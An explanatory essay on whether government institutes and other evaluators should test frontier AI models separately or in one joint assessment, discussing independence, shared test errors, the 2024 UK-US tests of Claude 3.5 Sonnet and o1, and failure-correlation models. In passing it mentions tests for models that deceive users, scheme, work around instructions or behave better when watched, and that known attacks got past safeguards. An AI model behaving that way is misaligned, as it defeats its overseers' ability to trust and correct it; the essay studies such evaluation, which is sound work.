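# Separate evaluators or one joint government assessment of frontier AI models

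## Who tests frontier models, and what separate and joint testing mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers test them for dangers before release, and increasingly government institutes, nonprofit organisations, commercial firms and university groups do too. An evaluator is any body outside the developer that tests a model and reports on it. Pre-deployment testing is the work an evaluator does before the developer releases the model. Several evaluators now test the same few models for much the same dangers, and it is an open question whether they should keep working separately or pool their work in one joint government assessment.

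### What the tests look for

Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, help a novice make a pathogen or a chemical weapon, or carry out a long task on its own. Others measure the safeguards that should keep users away from those capabilities, including refusals, filters and monitors. In these tests, the tester tries to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. Newer tests examine how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users, works around its instructions, or behaves better when it can tell it is being tested.

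These tests require different kinds of access from the developer. Capability testers want the safeguards off, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, developers often give the US government's testers models with safeguards reduced or removed for this purpose. Testing the safeguards themselves calls for the version the public will get, with safeguards on. Tests of tendencies go better if the evaluator can also read the model's written reasoning. An evaluator's access therefore limits which dangers it can find.

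Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. For example, a model that fails to find a software flaw when asked once, in a single message, may succeed when given a debugger, a hundred attempts and better instructions. If so, an evaluator who stopped after the single message would have underestimated the model by not trying hard enough.

A miss occurs when an evaluator reports no danger where there is one. Poor elicitation is one common cause, and a narrow choice of tests is another. For example, an evaluator might ask a model dangerous chemistry questions in English, see it refuse them all, and report that its safeguards are sound, although the model answers the same questions in another language. A false alarm is the opposite error, a report of danger where there is none. An evaluator might watch a model solve a hard hacking exercise and conclude that it can break into company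 networks, when its training data included the published solution and it fails on any unfamiliar network.

### The evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the British government's science and technology department. It tests leading models before and after deployment. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the subjects it tests as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and models' influence on people. The institute shares its findings with the developers, national security bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and counterparts abroad. It is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Its access depends on agreements, and third parties can put pressure on that access, as with the US request to withhold models from UK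 AISI.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though NIST's notices still use the older name as well. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially cyber, biological and chemical ones. CAISI also assesses the models of foreign adversaries and, unusually for a measurement laboratory, is responsible for guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by other governments.

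On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI said it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from elsewhere in the government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group for national security testing. The taskforce drew on more than ten agencies as of May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, so CAISI already pools expertise within one government.

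It was less clear what CAISI tests for. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber policy official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, wanted CAISI to publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with." NIST later took down its press release about the agreements.

Microsoft signed a different agreement with UK AISI at the same time. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company and NIST will jointly develop methods for adversarial testing, including shared datasets and workflows. With UK AISI, it will study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how conversational systems affect users in sensitive situations. This work may well produce better methods. But a company that helps write the tests is no longer fully independent of them, and two institutes that both work with it may pick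 up the same testing habits.

The American institute is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had cited a report that three of the institute's senior officials would move there. Critics fear that politics will affect its findings, while others expect the move to bring it more influence and perhaps more money.

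The Associated Press also wrote, too strongly, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on model reviews while the White House put a new executive order into effect. Yet NIST has since posted work on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, a joint test with UK AISI, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, open for comment until February 2027. Public reporting on American models does seem to have stopped, and those are the models other evaluators would most want to compare findings on.

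The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack, and is the only evaluator here that does not have to rely on a developer's consent. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and fine a provider that refuses access. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026, but the office still needs specialists to test the models.

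All three belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which ten governments formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, whose members share knowledge and try to agree on how to measure what advanced models can do. Membership does not entitle them to access any developer's model.

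Evaluators outside government include METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can finish on their own. Apollo Research, which started in London, specialises in deception and scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing its own aims. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a commercial security company that tests what models can do in cyberattacks. None of the three has legal powers, so they see unreleased models only when a developer invites them and agrees to the terms. Academic red teams, groups of university researchers who attack models' safeguards, mostly work with the access any customer has, or with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They therefore usually test models after release, but they are free to publish their findings.

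### The US voluntary framework

The White House took a hands-off approach to AI until spring 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for public release. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to set up two things, in consultation with NIST and others.

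One was a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order expressly does not create a licence or permit. Its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so other evaluators still handle biological risks and what a model tends to do without being told to.

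The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that major developers may stay out of such a scheme, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the danger. It also noted that the same administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies will presumably consider that suspension when deciding whether to volunteer.

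On 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had broken into other companies' computers, the White House said the framework was complete. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that an official did not immediately give details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said only participating companies would see the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. The text was still not public on 10 September, CBS News reported.

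On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for trusted partners. Outsiders therefore know the scheme's outline from the order but almost nothing about the tests. The paper mainly criticised the NSA's dual role in setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, check the assessments.

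A White House meeting in late September led to a further promise, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It includes evaluation by third parties, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in it. "Joint" refers to the companies making the commitment, which does not require the evaluators to work together.

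### Five arrangements, from separate to joint

People use "joint testing" for very different things. It helps to set them out by how much the evaluators pool.

1. *Unconnected evaluators.* Each body gets its own access, designs its own tests and reports to whomever it likes. A university group and a security company may test the same model in the same month without knowing of each other.
2. *Parallel testing with shared findings.* Two or more evaluators test the same model with their own methods and then compare what they found, much as the US and UK institutes did in 2024.
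3. *One test run jointly by two bodies.* The two agree on a test setup (the prompts, tools, software and limits through which they test the model), divide the work and publish one account. The test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by CAISI and UK AISI comes nearest to this.
4. *An exercise led by a few members for many.* A handful of institutes write the tests and the rules for scoring, and a larger group takes part or adopts the results, as in the International Network's exercises.
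5. *One assessment with one verdict on which all rely.* Several bodies pool their staff and methods and issue a single set of findings. Ministries, regulators and developers act on it and run no tests of their own.

A joint assessment in the strict sense means pooled staff, pooled methods and one set of findings. Two institutes can produce a joint assessment and still each test the model again separately. If everyone relies on a single verdict, nobody tests the model again, so there is no second test to catch a mistake. Almost everything that governments have so far called "joint" falls between fully separate testing and a single verdict: parallel testing, a test by two bodies, or an exercise led by a few. The American framework leans towards a single verdict because one agency decides which models are covered, but only for cyber capabilities, and other evaluators remain free to test.

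Testing is expensive, especially in specialists' time, so a deep joint assessment leaves less money for separate ones. A budget might pay for twelve specialists for a month. Working together, they can build a better test setup, spend longer on elicitation, and find a danger that a team of four would never reach. If they split into three teams of four, each team will miss more, but a danger goes unreported only if all three miss it. How much this helps depends on whether the teams miss different things. If they use the same benchmarks, get the same limited access from the developer, and try the same techniques, they will produce three shallow assessments that miss nearly the same dangers. If their errors differ, they may catch a danger that a joint team would miss because all twelve members shared a mistaken assumption.

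## What makes two evaluations independent of each other

Two evaluators are independent of each other if learning that one missed a danger does not make it more likely that the other missed it too. They need this independence to catch each other's mistakes. People usually call an evaluator independent when the developer does not control it. That matters for trust, but two such evaluators can still make the same mistake.

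### Two kinds of independence

An evaluator can have either kind of independence without the other. Suppose a government institute and a nonprofit both test whether a model will help someone make a chemical weapon. Neither takes the developer's money or shows it a draft. But they use the same public questions, the same software and the same AI model to grade the answers. The grader counts every answer that opens with a warning as a refusal. The model often gives a warning and then answers the question, so both evaluators report strong safeguards. Both are independent of the developer, but because they use the same methods, the nonprofit's report adds almost nothing to the institute's.

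Suppose the developer also hires a contractor and keeps the right to edit its report. The contractor's chemists question the model for a week and judge the answers themselves instead of relying on the faulty grader, so they notice the help that follows the warnings. But the developer can still cut this finding from the report. The contractor is therefore independent of the other evaluators but not of the developer.

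In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) listed scale, diversity and independence as separate strengths of third-party testing. By independence they meant freedom from commercial and contractual ties to developers, and they wanted the public to know whether a developer pays an evaluator or limits what the evaluator may disclose. They came closer to independence between evaluators in their point about diversity, arguing that people from different disciplines, institutions and places uncover blind spots that a uniform group would share.

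### What AEF-1 and PAAI require

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling a third-party evaluation independent. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator needs enough technical access, which means at least being free to put any query to the model and ideally being able to see its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

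SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write the standard, applies it under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, and says publicly if its access was too poor to judge a danger. It refuses funding that depends on its findings. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable.

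AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so two evaluators could meet every condition while running the same flawed test. The transparency condition helps because readers can see how much the evaluations have in common when evaluators disclose their tasks, software and settings. SecureBio also plans to disclose which of its tests are private, shared with collaborators or public.

Adan and colleagues' own framework, PAAI (Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence), starts earlier, with whether an evaluator's circumstances let it meet such conditions. They define independent evaluation as the freedom to choose methods, interpret results and communicate findings without undue influence from developers or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. Including suppliers matters because one evaluator may supply another's infrastructure. An evaluator must also be able to run and repeat its tests,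 and to keep doing so over time.

PAAI distinguishes design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how. In its strongest form, it covers the rules of the evaluation, such as what counts as harm, which automated graders to use and how to analyse the results. In a weaker form, it covers only content, such as tasks or translations that an evaluator contributes under someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test depends on.

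Evaluators often design their own tests but depend on others for the means to run them. Masakhane, an African research community, designed a benchmark called Uhura but ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI, so the companies controlled what Masakhane could see. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, designed its own tests and paid for its computing with a foundation grant, so no provider could withdraw that computing at will. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African projects and found that control over test design alone never produced more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run tests as part of independence. They found a similar division of authority in the International Network's joint exercises.

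Adan and colleagues were studying power, but their distinction also helps locate errors that two evaluations share. If two evaluators write their own tasks but a third party sets the scoring rules, a bad rule distorts both sets of results. If the evaluators design everything separately but access the model through one institute's account, any limit on that account affects both.

### What evaluators may share

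Test items are the most visible thing two evaluators can share. If the answer key is wrong for a question, both evaluators will make the same scoring error. If the items are public and the model saw the answers in training, both may wrongly conclude that it has a dangerous capability. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some tasks private and checking whether models do worse on them.

Evaluators who share a test setup and software can share errors even when their tasks differ. Inspect, the open-source framework that UK AISI built for running evaluations, saves other evaluators months of work, and its public code lets many people look for bugs. But a bug that nobody finds affects every user, and a poor default affects everyone who leaves it unchanged. If the software stops each command after three minutes, for example, a model that needs ten minutes will look weaker than it is.

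An automated grader's errors affect every test that uses it, as with the warnings in the example above. Using a different AI model as the grader may not fix this, because the two models may have learned similar habits from similar training data.

Evaluators can also share a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. If two institutes both picture a lone novice asking a chatbot for a recipe, neither would test whether the model helps a trained team fix a failed experiment. Institutes are more likely to share a threat model when their staff have similar backgrounds. A team of software engineers may think the hard part of making a pathogen is finding the instructions, and hiring a second team of software engineers would not correct that. A microbiologist would point to the laboratory work.

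Money affects independence more indirectly. Two evaluators that both hope for another contract from the same developer have the same reason to soften bad news. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that developers pay into a common fund. This would make each evaluator less dependent on a single client, but whoever ran the fund could steer all its recipients towards some dangers and away from others.

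Even evaluators with none of these things in common usually depend on the developer's choice of model version, safeguards, tools and time. If the developer supplies an early version with a fault, they all test the faulty version. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds the risk that the developer controls the notes and records of evaluators who work inside the company.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

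The British and American institutes' first two joint tests of unreleased models show how these links arise. In October 2024, UK AISI and US AISI (now CAISI) had limited-time access to Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. Their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published on 19 November, calls their tests "separate but complementary".

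Each institute ran its own tests. For cyber capabilities, US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 private. In both sets, the model had to break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text, the "flag", and had ten attempts at each challenge. For software, US AISI used a public set of tasks in which the model tries to improve another machine-learning model. UK AISI used 14 groups of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning.

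The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI also lists many connections between these tests. UK AISI had adapted just over half of its groups of software tasks from METR, which also supplied most of the estimates of how long the tasks take people. Any flaw in those tasks could therefore affect the results of two evaluators that seem unconnected. US AISI had converted its cyber and software tests to run on UK AISI's Inspect. Both institutes used the same basic agent design, in which the model proposes an action, the software carries it out and the model sees the result.

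The two institutes shared more in the safeguard tests. Both took harmful requests from the same three categories of HarmBench, a public collection, and US AISI borrowed attack methods from UK AISI. But they used different graders. US AISI used an unreleased version of the model being tested, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests, and adjusted the grading instructions until the scores roughly matched its staff's on 50 examples. UK AISI's grader marked each answer yes or no, and its staff checked samples of the answers marked yes. Both institutes concluded that known methods could get past the safeguards they tested.

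US AISI published its biology results, but UK AISI withheld its own. US AISI found that the model mostly scored below human experts on multiple-choice questions about research tasks, and did better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. There are good reasons to keep biology findings from the public, but nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the two sets of results agreed.

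UK AISI and US AISI shared some gaps. UK AISI's list of cyber skills included social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, but neither institute tested it. Hacking competitions suit automated scoring because a program can check whether the model found the flag, while deceiving a person is much harder to score. Because both institutes faced this practical constraint, they left out the same danger, though they acknowledged it.

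In December US AISI and UK AISI repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1, this time without safeguard tests. They published the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December, after the model's release on the 5th. Again only US AISI published biology results. US AISI had help from other agencies, including the National Security Agency on cyber and the National Institutes of Health on biology. The table gives the headline scores, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

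| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US cyber: 40 public challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK cyber: challenges at apprentice level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US software: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Faults in the version of o1 that was tested may well be part of the reason for its low software engineering score. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that OpenAI had given them an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Both institutes changed their agents to work around the faults, but said that a version better at using tools might score higher. On one group of UK tasks, which requires the model to work with tools that may be broken, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and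 the upgraded Sonnet 72%. UK AISI averaged seven groups of tasks with equal weight, so this group accounts for about 7 of the 17 points between the two models. Another evaluator with the same early version might have found the same weakness, but its agreement would have been no evidence about the o1 that the public received.

### Coverage and replication

The word "complementary" covers two benefits of having more than one evaluator, coverage and replication. Coverage means that evaluators test different things, as when one tests biology and another tests hacking. Replication means that they test the same thing in different ways, as when two evaluators use their own methods to find out whether a model can break into a company network. Coverage makes it less likely that a danger goes untested, but only replication lets one evaluator expose another's error. If the only evaluator testing biology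 misses a danger there, the evaluator testing hacking will not catch it.

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, similarly distinguishes between confirming a developer's safety claims, adding independent methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. Testing the same claim by an independent method is replication, and supplying missing expertise is coverage.

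The two institutes mostly tested different things in Sonnet and o1, even under the same heading. Under "software", US AISI tested how well the models could improve machine-learning models, while UK AISI tested a mixture of engineering and reasoning. The cyber tests came closer to replication, but US AISI found o1 ten points ahead of the upgraded Sonnet, while UK AISI found it ten points behind at apprentice level.

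The results have several possible explanations. The three challenges that only o1 solved in the US test were all in cryptography, so o1 may have been better only at cryptography. Its trouble with tools may have hurt it more in the UK tests. The difference may also be due to chance, since UK AISI had only 13 challenges at that level and ten points is little more than one challenge. Either set of challenges may also have been flawed. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right, because the two institutes used both different tasks and different setups.

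The safeguard tests on Sonnet came closest to replication. Both institutes sent the same kinds of request to the same model, partly using the same attack, and graded the answers separately. Their agreement is decent evidence that neither grader was badly wrong, but much weaker evidence about the requests and the attack, because the institutes shared them.

Repeating a test with the same items is also useful, though it checks less. Both institutes ran the upgraded Sonnet again in December as a comparison for o1. Its score on the US cyber challenges rose from 32.5% to 35%, a difference of one challenge in 40. The US software scores were far less stable. On the eight tasks in both sets of results, the upgraded Sonnet fell from 58% to 49%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, fell from 44% to 30%.

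The older model had presumably not become worse in a month, but US AISI had changed the limits. It now allowed more messages but capped the time a model could spend running tools at two hours per attempt. The longer a model had used tools in the first test, the more its score fell, from GPT-4o with an average of 59 minutes to the older Sonnet with 89. Three models are too few to prove that the cap caused this, but the fall of 14 points is larger than the gap between the upgraded Sonnet and its best rival in November. If both institutes had used the same cap from the start, neither would have had reason to suspect that it affected the scores.

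### The case for sharing tests

Differences between evaluators can expose errors, but many people who run evaluations argue, with good reason, that evaluators still need some common ground. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the first common guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, rests on the view that "we need shared ways to understand these systems". The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) likewise presents agreed practice as a way to make results comparable. Without common ground, a disagreement like the one over o1 doesn't show who is wrong, because an evaluator with a faulty test can always reply that the other was measuring something else.

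Developers have their own reason to want common tests. Scale AI, a commercial tester, announced in *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* that it would develop evaluations with US AISI so that developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. Testing once saves money and makes results easy to compare, but every institute that relied on the result would miss any problem the test missed.

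Evaluators can compare their results even if they share only some of their tests. Suppose both institutes had run ten common hacking challenges on o1 and the upgraded Sonnet, each with its own setup, alongside their separate challenges. If they had got the same scores on the common ten, the difference on the separate challenges would probably have come from the choice of challenges, and they could have looked at which skills each set required. If they had got different scores, the setups would have been the more likely cause. After repeating the challenges often enough to rule out chance, they could have swapped agents, time limits and graders one at a time until the scores matched. They would still need the separate challenges, because a flaw in the common ten would mislead both institutes.

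## How often several evaluators miss the same danger

The argument for keeping evaluators separate has three premises:

1. Each evaluator sometimes misses a danger.
2. Separate evaluators miss partly different dangers.
3. Someone acts on a danger that any one of them finds.

If evaluators sometimes miss dangers, their misses differ, and someone acts on a single alarm, then a danger gets through only when every evaluator misses it. Few people would dispute that evaluators miss things, and whether anyone acts on a single alarm depends on the rules that governments and developers adopt. The remaining question is how much the misses differ.

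Evaluators' errors are rarely independent, so multiplying their miss rates tends to overstate the benefit of separate evaluations. Suppose three evaluators each miss 20% of dangers. If their errors were independent, the chance that all three would miss a given danger would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Together they would find more than 99% of dangers, which hardly any joint team could match.

### Some dangers are harder to find than others

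Engineers met the same problem in software for aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors. To guard against programming mistakes, they proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority's answer. This method, called N-version programming, delivers its promised gains only if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why versions generally don't fail independently, even if the programmers never speak to each other.

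In their model, some inputs are harder than others. Of all the programmers who might have written the program, θ (theta) is the share whose version would fail on a given input. For evaluators, θ is the share of comparable evaluators who would miss a particular danger. The chance that k of these evaluators, picked at random, all miss that danger is θ to the power k. To get the chance for dangers in general, we average θ to the power k over all dangers.

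Suppose an evaluator has a 5% chance of missing each of the easier four-fifths of dangers and an 80% chance of missing each of the hard fifth. It misses 20% overall (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8). The chance that two such evaluators both miss a danger is 13% (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8²), compared with 4% if their errors were independent. For three evaluators it is 10.25%, nearly thirteen times the 0.8% that independent errors would give.

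If the first evaluator misses a danger, the danger is probably a hard one, because 80% of an evaluator's misses come from the hard fifth of dangers. The second evaluator's chance of missing it is therefore 65% rather than 20%. If both miss it, it is almost certainly hard, and the third has a 79% chance of missing it too.

Eckhardt and Lee proved that versions fail independently only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. The chance that two versions fail together is higher than it would be if they failed independently, by exactly the variance of θ, which is 0.09 in the example. So evaluators who share no staff, money or software will still miss the same dangers if they work in similar ways and some dangers are harder to find than others. Any tasks and software they do share can only increase this overlap.

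*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual, because its parameters are difficult to estimate in practice. We can't look up θ for a hidden chemistry capability, for example. But we do know in which direction the simple sum is wrong for evaluators of one kind, because dangers clearly differ in how hard they are to find. An AI model that gives a dangerous recipe when asked in English is easier to catch than one that helps only at the fortieth step of a technical conversation.

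Adding similar evaluators still helps, though slowly. In the example, ten of them would all miss the same 2.1% of dangers. But if each similar evaluator is certain to miss a particular danger (θ = 1), adding more of them won't help find it. A third institute that relied on automatic scoring in 2024 would probably have left out social engineering, as the American and British institutes did.

### Using different methods

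Eckhardt and Lee treated all the versions as coming from one pool of programmers. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods and showed that using different methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. In the extended model, each danger has a separate difficulty for each method, and the chance that both methods miss it is the product of the two difficulties. If the dangers that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two methods can miss the same danger less often than independent evaluators would.

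For example, one evaluator might have chemists question the model by hand, while another has software try each task thousands of times. The chemists would tend to miss a capability that appears once in a thousand attempts, and the software would tend to miss subtle laboratory advice that its grader doesn't score as useful. Suppose each method misses 80% of the fifth of dangers that are hardest for it and 5% of all others, and the two hard fifths do not overlap. Each evaluator again misses 20% overall. Together they miss 4% (0.8 × 0.05) of the dangers in the two hard fifths and 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) of the rest, or 1.75% of all dangers.

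The table gives the share of dangers that every evaluator misses. In the last column, the evaluators divide as evenly as possible between the two methods.

| Number of evaluators | Independent errors | One method | Two methods, separate hard fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.0% | 1.75% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.25% | 0.69% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.6% | 0.03% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 2.1% | below 0.001% |

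It would take eleven evaluators with the same method to do as well as two with different methods. This advantage depends heavily on the assumption that no danger falls in the hard fifth for both methods. If half of the dangers in each hard fifth were also hard for the other method, the two evaluators would together miss 7.4%. If the hard fifths were identical, they would miss 13.0%, the same as two evaluators with the same method.

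These figures also show roughly how good a joint team would have to be. If pooling staff and money cut the share of missed dangers from 20% to 8%, the joint team would miss fewer dangers than three similar evaluators, but clearly more than two evaluators with different methods and far more than evaluators with truly independent errors.

A joint team could also use both methods. In the model, the benefit comes from using different methods, and separate organisations matter only to the extent that they preserve that variety. They may well do so, because a joint team has to agree on how to spend its time, and near a deadline it will be tempted to drop the method that most of its members trust less.

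### Averaging measurements

Evaluators also produce measurements that someone may want to average, such as the length of task a model can complete. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with related errors give only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

In the simplest case, n evaluators make equally precise measurements, and the errors of any two have the same correlation ρ (rho). This is 0 if the errors have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. If each measurement has variance σ², the average of all n has variance (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average of m independent measurements has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

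m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between evaluators' errors is ρ = 0.5, two evaluators are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, three to 1.5 and ten to 1.8. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of evaluators is equivalent to more than two independent ones. Averaging cancels only the part of the error that differs between evaluators. If they all use METR's estimates of how long tasks take people, for example, and those estimates are 20% too high, their average will be too high as well, even with a hundred evaluators.

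The effective number is designed for averages, and it can mislead if we use it for misses. Even a correct value of ρ for every pair of evaluators does not determine how often all of them miss together. Consider two situations:

- In one, evaluators never miss about 69% of dangers, and each has a 65% chance of missing any of the rest.
- In the other, every evaluator always misses the same 12% of dangers, and each has roughly a 9% chance of missing any other.

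In both situations, each evaluator misses 20% of dangers and each pair jointly misses 13%, so ρ is the same. But going from two evaluators to ten would cut the share of dangers they all miss from 13% to 0.4% in the first situation and only to 12% in the second.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe shared failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved them right for language models and tested the result on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted only 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also be errors in the answer key, which would make every model appear to fail. Still, measuring how often a group of evaluators fails together requires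 counting the cases in which all of them failed, because pairwise correlations can underestimate the rate.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The first large test of independence used programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities, 3,000 miles apart, write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

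They then ran every program on a million further test cases and compared the output with that of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 such cases, given how often each failed on its own. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

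The faults that programs shared were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but can give different results when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Keeping the students apart stopped them from copying one another, but they still found the same parts of the problem hard.

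Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that students had written small programs as a class exercise, without a strict development method or enough testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own later experiment with six programs, in which they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

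In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed far less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They added that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not published the figures needed to test independence. Their specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left their programmers less room to differ.

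The reply is convincing on the main point. A larger NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also supported it. In that study, four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to the critics' own. According to Knight and Leveson, it also found that the programs did not fail independently, and one of the critics had taken part in it. The critics were right that the amount of overlap may depend on who writes the programs and how. Knight and Leveson had themselves limited their conclusion to the one problem they used.

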